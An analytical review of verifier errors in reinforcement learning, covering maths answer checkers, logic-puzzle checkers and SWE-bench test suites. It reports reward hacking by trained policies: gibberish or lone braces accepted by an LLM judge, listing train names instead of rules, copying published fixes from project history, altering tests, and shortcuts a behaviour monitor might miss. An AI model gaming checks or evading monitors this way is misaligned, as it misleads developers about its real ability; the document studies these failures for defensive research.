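The evidence that recall falls with stronger models comes from the Hugging Face checker. Its recall averaged about 92% on two models that write long chains of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the 32B version, and was clearly higher on the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues explain that only advanced models solve some complex problems, and the checker's rules misjudge the answers to those problems.

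A rule-based checker receives only the extracted answer and the key, so the policy's strength and the problem's difficulty can affect its verdict only through how those two expressions are written. The immediate cause of an error is therefore always the answer's format. The open question is why stronger policies write correct answers in more awkward ways.

The whole fall in recall could occur because stronger policies solve more of the hard problems. In an invented example, suppose a checker accepts 98% of correct answers to easy problems and 80% of correct answers to hard ones, whichever policy wrote them. A weak policy solves 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, and a strong policy solves 95% and 60%. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, recall is 96% for the weak policy and 91% for the strong one, even though the checker treats both policies the same way. Comparing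 recall only on problems that all four policies solved would remove this effect, but Huang and colleagues do not report that comparison. In their results for the 32B model alone, the Hugging Face checker's recall drops from 0.95 on MATH to 0.88 on Skywork-OR1, which shows that recall does depend on the problems.

Habits of notation could also contribute, since both of the stronger models were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and may share its style. Parameter count explains little, because each pair contains a 7B and a 32B model.

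Other work isolates the effect of answer format. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests checkers on rewritten answer keys that are certified to be equivalent to the originals, so no person or model has to decide whether a rejection is a mistake. In an audit of this kind, Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on formats it was supposed to handle. The test involved no policy, so the policy's strength cannot explain the spread. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 cases in which the Hugging Face checker and the language model o3 disagreed about answers such as equations, sets and matrices. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of them.

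The best-supported explanation is thus task shift, because answers are more complicated. Policy shift may also contribute through differences in notation. Better rules can fix much of the problem, but developers would have to keep writing them as their policies begin to solve problems with new kinds of answers.

### Training against the checkers

Huang and colleagues next used the checkers as rewards for Qwen2.5-7B. Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write eight answers to each problem. Each answer gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and its influence on the policy is proportional to its advantage:

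A = (r − mean reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight)

If all eight answers to a problem get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. A checker that rejects correct answers for their notation can cause this, since a policy tends to use the same notation in all eight. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty, which all eight share, may explain part of it.

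A false positive has the most influence on problems that the policy cannot solve. If the checker wrongly accepts one answer and rejects the other seven, the accepted answer has an advantage of 2.6. If the checker also accepts six of the other seven, the advantage of that wrong answer is 0.38.

Huang and colleagues trained one policy with the Hugging Face rules alone and others with hybrids, in which a language model judges only the answers that the rules reject. The first hybrid used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without further training. The second used the same model after they fine-tuned it to reason more concisely about whether two answers match. Fine-tuning raised the model's average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. These figures look low because they cover only the answers that the rules rejected.

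At regular points in training, GPT-4o scored a fresh sample of 1,000 answers as a reference. With the tuned checker, the training reward jumped after about 450 iterations, but the reference reward did not. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. In one case, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy's whole answer was an opening brace. In its written reasoning, the checker treated the brace as a set containing 0.3, argued that such a set equals 0.3, and accepted the answer. Benchmark accuracy then collapsed. With the untuned checker, the training and reference rewards did not diverge in this way.

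At their best checkpoints, the policies trained with rules alone averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the untuned hybrid and 55.6% for the tuned one. The last figure overstates how well the tuned checker worked, because it omits the collapse, and a developer without a reference judgement would not know when to stop training. The ranking of the two hybrids is also uncertain, since the first version of the paper gave 58.1% for the tuned hybrid and 58.3% for the untuned one. Those scores probably differ from the later ones because the first version scored the 40-problem AMC benchmark on a single attempt per problem.

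The exploitation is better established than these averages, since it recurred on two other sets of training problems. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged at about step 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5%, against 58.7% with rules. On WebInstruct-Verified, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's score on a science benchmark fell from 36.4% to 35.9%, whereas training with rules alone raised it to 41.4%.

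The static test could not have predicted this, because neither it nor the tuning data included answers consisting of a single brace. Both contained ordinary attempts at maths problems. The tuning data had about 20,000 examples, built from another model's answers to 1,000 problems. GPT-4o labelled both datasets, so part of the tuned checker's higher score may reflect GPT-4o's labelling habits rather than better mathematics.

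GPT-4o is an imperfect reference during training too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which single symbols and stock opening phrases led it to approve 14.6% of wrong answers on average. GPT-4o rejected enough of the policy's nonsense to expose the collapse, but it may have missed a subtler exploit. Its kappa of 0.93 was measured on 200 ordinary answers, so that score is weak evidence of its reliability on nonsense.

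Higher static accuracy can also fail to help even when the policy does not visibly exploit the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one study, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate trained one improved a policy by only 0.8 points. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a coding experiment that used a 4-billion-parameter judge for one policy and a 30-billion-parameter judge for another. When each judge was measured on its own policy's programs, the smaller one had high recall but lower precision than the larger one, and its policy ended up worse. The paper cautions that this comparison cannot separate the effects of false positives from those of false negatives.

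### A flaw that the policy did not exploit

To find out why only one checker had failed, Huang and colleagues tried to fool a range of model-based checkers with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including stray symbols, gibberish and text asserting that the answer is correct. They measured how often each checker accepted these answers on 471 problems.

| Language model in the hybrid | Recall | Precision | Worthless answers accepted | Exploited in training |
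|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B model | 0.49 | 0.68 | 12.3% | no |
| The same model, tuned | 0.62 | 0.73 | 18.8% | yes |
| general-verifier | 0.86 | 0.90 | 7.7% | no |
| xVerify-3B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.4% | no |

The untuned checker had the same kind of weakness as the tuned one, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suppose that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, training a stronger policy with the untuned checker could collapse as it did with the tuned one.

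*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalizes such latent flaws. The set of wrong answers that a verifier accepts stays fixed during training, and only the policy's probability of producing one of them changes. That probability can be close to zero for the policies that generated the answers in a static test.

The attack study fits the "too weak" explanation poorly. Both training runs started from the same policy, and in one of them the policy produced single symbols and gibberish. The untuned checker accepted single symbols nearly as often as the tuned one (24% against 30%) and gibberish about twice as often (21% against 11%). Since the policy could write these answers for one checker, it could have written them for the other.

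The reward may have differed instead. For each problem, the attack study drew one example at random from each kind of worthless answer. An acceptance rate of 30% for stray symbols could therefore mean that every symbol passes 30% of the time, or that one symbol nearly always passes and the rest rarely do. In the second case, a policy in training can settle on the symbol that nearly always passes. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which a policy did not learn to use a trigger that earned the reward only half the time, because the gain was too small.

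Chance could also explain the result. In another experiment from their survey, training against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed. Huang and colleagues report only one run with the untuned checker. By the calculation behind the rule of three, one run without exploitation shows, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of exploitation is below 95%. Ten such runs would lower that bound to 26%.

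To separate these explanations, experimenters could freeze the untuned checker and train policies of several sizes from one model family against it, with at least ten seeds per size and the same number of sampled answers. The problems should have whole-number answers, so that an exact comparison can replace GPT-4o. The experimenters would record how often each policy writes each kind of worthless answer and how often the checker accepts it. If the 7B policy was too weak, larger policies should exploit the checker more often, and the 7B policy should start to exploit it if first fine-tuned on a few successful exploits. If the fine-tuned policy then stops using the exploits, the payoff was too small. If some 7B runs without this fine-tuning collapse, the original result was luck.

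Parts of this experiment have been run. Gupta and Joshi report a coding study in which policies could overwrite the tests that graded them. After fine-tuning on a dataset in which 1.2% of examples contained such cheating, two of six models began to cheat within 100 training steps. The other four cheated little or not at all, so showing a policy the exploit is not always enough to make it cheat. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven deliberately degraded verifiers and scores every output with an exact verifier. It varies the verifier and keeps the policy's size fixed, but testing for latent flaws requires a fixed verifier and policies of different sizes.

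How far a developer could foresee the problem depends on where exploits come from. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts. In one, the policy inherits its exploits from the base model and training adds little, so a large sample from the untrained policy would reveal most of the danger. In the other, training amplifies traces too rare to notice beforehand, and such a sample might not reveal most of the danger because training covers so many more answers. Huang and colleagues' policy had written about 3.7 million answers by iteration 450, at 1,024 problems per iteration and eight answers per problem. A kind of answer that occurs once in a million would have turned up three or four times, even if training had not made it more common, while a sample of a few thousand would almost certainly miss it.

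### Generative and discriminative checkers

Generative checkers reason in writing before giving a verdict, while discriminative checkers give the verdict directly. In the attack study, the two discriminative checkers, both from the xVerify family, accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the worthless answers. The generative checkers accepted between 1.2% and 23.7%.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a hybrid verifier that included xVerify-3B. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward at every reported point up to step 550. Accuracy on the competition problems of AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% and did not collapse late in training. The small reward gap doesn't rule out an exploit, because false positives and false negatives offset each other, but the steady rise in accuracy makes a large one unlikely.

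When a checker writes out its reasoning, a worthless answer can influence the verdict, as the brace example shows. But this was one run, and the checkers differed in training data as well as form. xVerify was trained on about 190,000 examples, and the tuned checker on 20,000. The generative checker general-verifier also held up during training, even though it accepted 18% of the gibberish. Size matters too, since the general-purpose Qwen2.5 judges accepted 3.7% of worthless answers at 7 billion parameters and 1.2% at 72 billion, but the version specialised in mathematics still accepted 12.0% at 72 billion.

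Aggarwal and colleagues take the opposite view of verifiers that work without an answer key, arguing that reward models which output only a score are prone to reward hacking because they do not reason. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes several cases where policies exploited models that score individual reasoning steps. Both views may be right for different tasks. A verifier has to reason to judge a solution without a key, whereas comparing an answer with a key often means recognising equivalent notation.

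### Evidence from stronger policies

The best evidence on stronger models comes from logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave language models descriptions of trains, some of them eastbound, and asked for a general rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The standard checker applies the rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the correct labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule. To catch this, Helff and colleagues also tested the same output on a copy of the puzzle with the trains renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of the original names fails.

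This checker is a deterministic program with an answer key, but it can accept wrong answers because it tests whether a rule produces the correct labels instead of testing the rule itself. The table covers the 250 hardest puzzles. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, uses the renamed puzzle as the reference.

| Policy | Solved | Shortcuts accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
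| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 76% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 3% |

Whether a stronger model takes more shortcuts depends on what made it stronger. More computation per answer made GPT-5 mini solve more puzzles but take more shortcuts. Longer reinforcement learning also increased shortcuts in the OLMo models. Version 3 took none, while version 3.1, which had the same training for longer, took 13 across all 1,000 puzzles. But GPT-5 took only one shortcut on the hardest puzzles, far fewer than the smaller GPT-5 nano, or than GPT-5 mini at medium or high effort. GPT-5 failed on almost as many of these puzzles as GPT-5 mini did at high effort, so solving more puzzles does not alone explain why it took fewer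 shortcuts. The difference could come from size or from training, since OpenAI has not published how it trained these models.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) also finds that more capable policies exploit less. It trains models to back their answers with evidence that a program can check, and bluffing is less common among models that are better at producing this evidence. Listing trains or bluffing takes little skill, so a policy has less to gain from either once it can earn the reward honestly. Pan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in traffic agents, because larger networks discovered a strategy that smaller ones could not find.

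Helff and colleagues also tested whether the standard checker causes the gap between scores on the original and renamed puzzles. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the copy rewarded by the standard checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The copy rewarded on the renamed puzzles showed no gap. A developer who stopped the first run at step 200 would not have seen the problem with the standard checker.

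None of these training runs used a policy close to the strongest models of 2026. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and the policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. The survey therefore covers little work that could test whether Huang and colleagues' results hold for a much larger policy.

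## Test suites for software repair

Many different edits can fix the same bug, so a software repair can't be checked against an answer key. Developers instead run tests, small programs that call part of the software with chosen inputs and check the results. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known benchmark that uses this method, *SWE-bench*, by filtering about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and passed some technical checks.

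In each task, the policy receives the text of the issue and the code from before the developers fixed it. The edits it makes to the code are called a patch. The benchmark then runs two kinds of test that the policy has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix, and they detect damage to the rest of the program. A patch counts as a success only if it passes all the tests of both kinds.

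### What the before-and-after check establishes

Jimenez and colleagues validated the tests by running them on the code before and after the developers' fix. They kept a task only if at least one test changed from failing to passing. This excludes tests that never touch the bug and tests that the real fix does not pass.

For each task, the tests are validated on two outputs: the unrepaired code, which is wrong, and the developers' fix, which is correct. No policy wrote either of them. The unrepaired code is easy to reject because it attempts no repair, and the fix is easy to accept because the developers usually wrote the tests to go with it. Even if the fix were drawn at random from all correct solutions, its acceptance would show only that the tests accept more than 5% of correct solutions, with 95% confidence.

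Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe two ways tests can misjudge a patch. A test may cover only one example of the required behaviour, so a patch that handles only that example passes. A test may also depend on a name or an error message from the developers' fix, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails. About 60% of SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

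This weakness predates language models. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of earlier repair programs, which found patches that passed the tests but broke the software. In one setup for the programming language PHP, the program being repaired helped determine whether its own tests passed.

### Wrong patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) give an example from the mathematics library SymPy in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* When users turned off automatic evaluation and created a point, SymPy gave an error wrongly stating that the point's coordinates were imaginary. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, whereas an agent called CodeStory made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but SymPy then accepted points with imaginary coordinates, a case the benchmark's tests did not cover.

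Wang and colleagues examined passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with the fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. A difference need not be an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by about six points.

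In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write wrong patches that the existing tests accepted, and then write new tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

These counts also give a rough false positive rate for the original tests. The 30 agents attempted 500 tasks each, so 3,959 patches failed the original tests. If all of those patches were wrong and the new tests are right, the original tests accepted 36% of the wrong patches. The same calculation gives 44% for the top agent and 35% for the runner-up, so an agent's score has no simple link to the share of its wrong patches that pass.

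The two studies used different methods to find errors, so the rise from 11% to nearly 20% does not show that newer agents get more wrong patches past the tests. The higher figure also depends on some debatable verdicts. In one task from the web framework Django, the new tests rejected 25 patches because the patches would fail if a database password were a number instead of text. The issue called for reorganising the code that passes the password to another program, and people could disagree about whether it also required support for numeric passwords. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that only enforced details of the developers' fix, but they still used that fix as the standard of correct behaviour.

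### Human screening and the 2026 audit

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI used the most severe of their ratings. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one such task, the issue was that a setting had no effect, but passing the hidden test required a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the policy could not see.

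OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest. Its model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Some of the increase came from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

The screening concentrated on false negatives, where tests reject valid solutions. Reviewers rated this problem on a scale, but they had only a free-text field for other problems in which to report tests that were too easy to satisfy. This emphasis made sense in 2024, when OpenAI was concerned that SWE-bench underestimated what models could do. It also helps explain why Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found so many wrong patches passing in a benchmark that people had checked.

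By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 82 tasks (59.4%).

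In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For the code-checking tool Pylint, for example, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A correct patch without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

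The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The o3 model solved those consistently, so their tests can almost certainly be passed, but they may well be too lenient. The audit was unlikely to find many lenient tests because it sampled tasks that o3 often failed.

The tests had contained these flaws since the benchmark's release, and the 2024 reviewers were looking for flaws of this kind. The reviewers probably missed them because it is hard to imagine every correct solution that a test might reject. Stronger models later wrote such solutions, and OpenAI found that they often implemented the described fix correctly but failed on requirements they hadn't been given.

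The audit also found signs that models had seen some of the tasks or fixes in training, a problem that can grow with each new model. The projects and their fixes are public, so they can end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the Django version that had introduced it. OpenAI also tested models from three companies, itself included, and each model could reproduce details of some fixes or task descriptions.

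If a policy reproduces a correct patch from memory, the tests should accept it, but passing them doesn't show that the policy could repair a bug whose fix it has never seen.

### Defects near the ceiling

A fixed number of flawed tasks distorts a benchmark more as policies improve. Suppose that the tests of 82 of the 500 tasks reject every correct solution, that the other tests make no mistakes, and that a policy is equally likely to solve either kind of task. If it really solves a share s of the tasks, then

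reported score = (1 − 0.164) · s

The recall of the tests is 83.6% for every policy. The share of failed patches that are actually correct is

0.164 · s / (1 − reported score)

| Reported score | Tasks really solved | Failed patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 33.2% (GPT-4o in 2024) | 39.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 59.8% | 20% |
| 74.9% (best score around August 2025) | 89.6% | 59% |
| 80.9% (best score in early 2026) | 96.8% | 83% |

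In the first row, a failed test nearly always means the patch is wrong, but by the last row it usually means the test itself is wrong. The tests' error rates are the same in both rows, so anyone monitoring only those rates would have had no warning of this change.

Flawed tests also make policies harder to compare. Under these assumptions, a policy that has not memorized any fixes can score at most 83.6%, which is less than three points, or about 14 tasks, above the best score. A policy that memorized the fixes for 14 of the flawed tasks would gain as much as one that learned to solve every remaining sound task. The exact percentages are only illustrative, because in the real benchmark some flawed tests accept some correct solutions and lenient tests raise scores.

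### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks need longer patches and come from projects in several programming languages. The tests still come from the developers' pull requests.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a benchmark and acknowledges that its tests accept only a narrow set of solutions. The benchmark therefore gives the policy a list of requirements and the names and signatures that the tests expect. Without this information, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored much lower. This remedy steers policies towards solutions that the tests accept, but the tests remain as narrow as before, and the remedy fails wherever the list is incomplete.

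On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, investigator agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, which covered the whole set and classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

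The best score, 80.3%, is higher than the share of sound tasks, which is about 70%. Lenient tests explain only part of the gap. They were the main flaw in 4% of tasks according to the agents and 9% according to the engineers. A policy that passed all of those tasks and every sound one would score 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers'. The best policy must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks by the first count, or 36 by the second, that reviewers faulted mainly for overly strict tests or an incomplete or misleading description.

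The reviewers may have been too harsh on some of these tasks, and a policy can sometimes guess a missing detail. It may also have found the published fix. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The model's score fell sharply when the evaluators removed the project's history and restricted internet access. Jain's figure comes from an audit by an AI agent at Cursor, which sells a coding tool, but other reports describe similar problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories. A blog post, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), reports that the model GLM-5.2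 scored 21 points lower under anti-hacking rules than it ordinarily did.

OpenAI's figures of 4% and 9% probably understate how common lenient tests are. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for roughly half of a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, about the same share as in SWE-bench Verified. Part of the difference arises because a test suite can have room for improvement without being broken. But OpenAI also closely reviewed only the tasks its filter had flagged, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include cases where a lenient test accepted a wrong patch.

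Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* argues that both benchmarks were designed for less capable models, though it is promoting a rival benchmark. The audits only partly support the argument. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions was just as faulty when policies solved 2% of the tasks, although it barely affected the score then. Access to the published fix, however, does harm only if the policy uses it.

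### Tests as a training reward

Developers also use such tests to train coding agents, and this training can reward agents for exploiting any flaw in the tests. *The Verification Horizon*, published by Alibaba's Qwen team in June 2026, describes a large-scale automated pipeline that turns pull requests into training tasks. Each task has a script that runs the tests and reports pass or fail. The script must report a fail before the pull request's fix is applied and a pass afterward. If it doesn't, an agent rewrites the script until it does.

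This check again lets poor tasks through. In one example, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for an unrelated operator. Another test required an output message with a spelling mistake. The Qwen team built a language-model agent to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or tests that do not match them. In its best configuration, the agent judged the match between tests and instructions with 76% precision and 87% recall against human labels.

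These defects were far more common in tasks that an earlier Qwen model never solved than in tasks it usually solved, which is consistent with OpenAI's experience with tasks that models often failed. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two public benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

Better tests cannot show how an agent arrived at its patch. The Qwen team distinguishes two ways that agents pass tests improperly. Some exploit leaks in the environment that exist before the agent starts, such as a project history that includes the future fix, or test files that the agent can edit. Engineers can close many of these leaks in advance. Others use policy-dependent shortcuts, which arise from how the agent looks for information, for instance when it searches outside the project for the published solution. The Qwen team argues that hardening the environment cannot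 fully prevent these shortcuts.

How much hardening can prevent depends on what the tasks need. The Qwen team cut off network access only for tasks that didn't need it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research organisation runs this benchmark without network access and deletes all project history after the date of the issue. This leaves an agent almost no way to look up the fix, though the agent may still remember it.

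Leaks can also survive in environments that engineers believe are clean. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped to about 64% over a weekend. The task environments still contained project history from which the agent could recover the solution. The engineers became suspicious because the model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks.

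The Qwen team hardened its environments and then had an automated reviewer examine the runs of one policy, Qwen-Turbo. The policy passed the tests in 59.99% of all runs.

| Behaviour in the run | Share of runs | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a solution artifact | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking for information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
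| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Altering the test set-up | 8.25% | 41.47% |

A solution artifact is a copy of the fix itself. The Qwen team interprets the low pass rates in the last three rows as a sign that hardening had reduced the benefit of these behaviours. But agents may turn to them mainly when a task is hard, and the pass rate would then be low even if the behaviours helped. Only a comparison between runs on the same task could show whether they did. For the same reason, the high pass rate for retrieved solutions may overstate or understate the advantage of retrieving them.

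Retrieved solutions made up about 5% of all passes at this point, but training can increase that share. Suppose each round of training reproduced the mix of runs that passed, and the pass rates stayed the same. The ratio of runs that retrieve the solution to runs that do not would grow by 22% per round, and after 16 rounds more than half of all runs would retrieve it. Real training is not this simple, but the calculation shows how a 12-point advantage can accumulate.

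The Qwen team counts such runs as false positives, even though the copied patch may repair the program perfectly. This makes sense if the verifier is meant to judge the whole run. Training is supposed to teach the policy to repair bugs that have no published fix, although a user with a broken program might be glad of a copied one.

### The behaviour monitor

The Qwen team's remedy was a second verifier, a behaviour monitor that checks a log of the agent's commands, network access, opened and edited files and final patch. It compares the log with a list of suspicious patterns, each of which specifies the evidence to look for, the information that might leak and how to respond. When a run matches a high-risk pattern, the training algorithm reduces its reward, even if the patch passes every test.

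The list grows during training. At regular intervals, the team samples runs from the current policy, prioritising those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A language-model reviewer checks them for shortcuts not yet on the list. The team adds any that recur and uses the new list for the next stage of training. The monitor therefore doesn't penalise a shortcut until it has appeared more than once in the sampled runs.

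The evaluation labels a run that passes the tests "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" if it doesn't. Averaged over three benchmarks, hacked passes fell from 28.57% of runs without the monitor to 0.56% with it, while clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The table's first column of figures is the sum of the other two.

| Benchmark (without → with monitor) | All passes | Clean passes | Hacked passes |
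|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% → 65.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% → 67.2% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% → 50.4% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% |
| Average | 68.8% → 61.1% | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% |

The ordinary score fell on all three benchmarks, so a developer who relied on the tests alone would have concluded that the monitor made the policy worse. The training curves show a similar conflict. Late in training, the rate of clean passes dropped sharply without the monitor, even though the pass rate stayed high. The clean rate did not collapse when the monitor was used.

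The 20-point rise in clean passes may overstate how much better the policy became at repairing software, because a run that uses a shortcut counts as a failure even if the agent could have solved the task without it. When training discourages the shortcut, the agent may solve the same task properly.

The published averages suggest that much of the gain came this way. Without the monitor, about 62% of runs triggered no alarm, and 65% of those passed the tests. With the monitor, nearly 99% triggered no alarm, and 61% of those passed. The number of unflagged runs rose by more than half, while their success rate hardly changed. If the unmonitored policy took shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, its unflagged runs were on easier ones, and the monitored policy may be better than this comparison suggests. The figures do not show how much its skill improved.

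### How clean the clean passes are

The Qwen team's measure has a more serious limitation, because the monitor that shapes the reward also determines which passes count as clean. A shortcut that the monitor misses earns the full reward in training and is counted as a proper success in the results. The policy can reduce its penalties either by giving up shortcuts or by switching to ones the monitor does not detect, and both lower the hacked rate.

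The whole gain would disappear if about a third of the monitored policy's clean passes were undetected shortcuts and all of the unmonitored policy's clean passes were genuine. The regular search for new patterns makes such a large share less likely, but it is still possible, since more than a third of the unmonitored policy's runs triggered the alarm.

The reported improvement may also be too small. The team updated the list by studying the policy that was training with the monitor. The unmonitored policy may have developed other shortcuts that were never added to the list, in which case some of its passes counted as clean would be improper. The monitor may also raise false alarms, because an agent can have an innocent reason to consult a project's history. *The Verification Horizon* gives precision and recall for the filter that selects tasks, but not for the monitor.

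An independent measurement could resolve much of this. The experimenters could run both finished policies in an environment with no network access and no later project history, where the policies could hardly look up the fix. If the monitored policy's clean passes were genuine, its score should stay near 60%. The experimenters could also add new hidden tests to catch code written only to satisfy the visible ones, and reviewers who had not seen the monitor's list could read a random sample of clean passes. If the reviewers found no shortcuts in 300 passes, the rule of three would put the true share of shortcuts below 1%, provided the reviewers can recognise them.

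The Qwen team could run part of this test. In a separate experiment where agents build whole software projects, it disabled network access during evaluation so that the agents had to rely on their own abilities.

### Fixed and updated verifiers

*The Verification Horizon* concludes from this work that no fixed reward function can stay effective as policies grow more capable, so developers would have to keep updating their verifiers along with their policies. The experiments with the monitor support only the narrower claim that one fixed reward, the test results, stopped being a good guide when one policy trained against it for long enough in an environment where shortcuts remained available.

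The Qwen team compared training without a monitor to training with one that it kept updating, but not to training with a fixed monitor. The updates could explain the improvement, although the first version of the monitor's list of shortcuts might have achieved nearly the same. Searching for a published fix, for example, is an obvious shortcut that a list written before training could have included.

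The experiments also do not separate the effect of a more capable policy from that of a longer search for flaws, because the collapse occurred within a single training run, where the policy's skill and the optimisation pressure increased together. Training a weak and a strong policy against the same fixed reward for the same number of steps would show whether the strong one exploits it sooner.

The paper's theoretical argument does not show that a fixed verifier must get worse as policies improve. It cites Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, a non-trivial property of what programs do. This rules out a perfect general test of whether a program is correct. But a verifier can still avoid false positives by rejecting every program it cannot prove correct, though it will then reject many good ones. The theorem concerns all possible programs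 and applies whether the policy is weak or strong.

The paper's more practical argument is that people rarely state everything they want. They often notice a missing requirement only when they see an output that violates it. A stronger policy can produce outputs that nobody foresaw, so it is likely to expose more missing requirements. This is a good reason to expect fixed test suites to fail eventually on open-ended work, but a weaker one for tasks with a complete and exact specification. For example, when Helff and colleagues rewarded a policy on logic puzzles with renamed trains, their fixed checker showed no growing gap during the run.

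Updating the monitor also shifts part of the problem to the reviewer, which is itself a verifier. The monitor improves only if the reviewer recognises new shortcuts. If every fixed verifier eventually fails, developers have to update the reviewer too, and they need a way to check that each new version is better than the last. The Qwen team expects that the agent it uses to evaluate whole projects will also need updating, because a judge calibrated on weak policies may fail to tell apart the good outputs of strong ones. The team proposes regular updates but does not test them.

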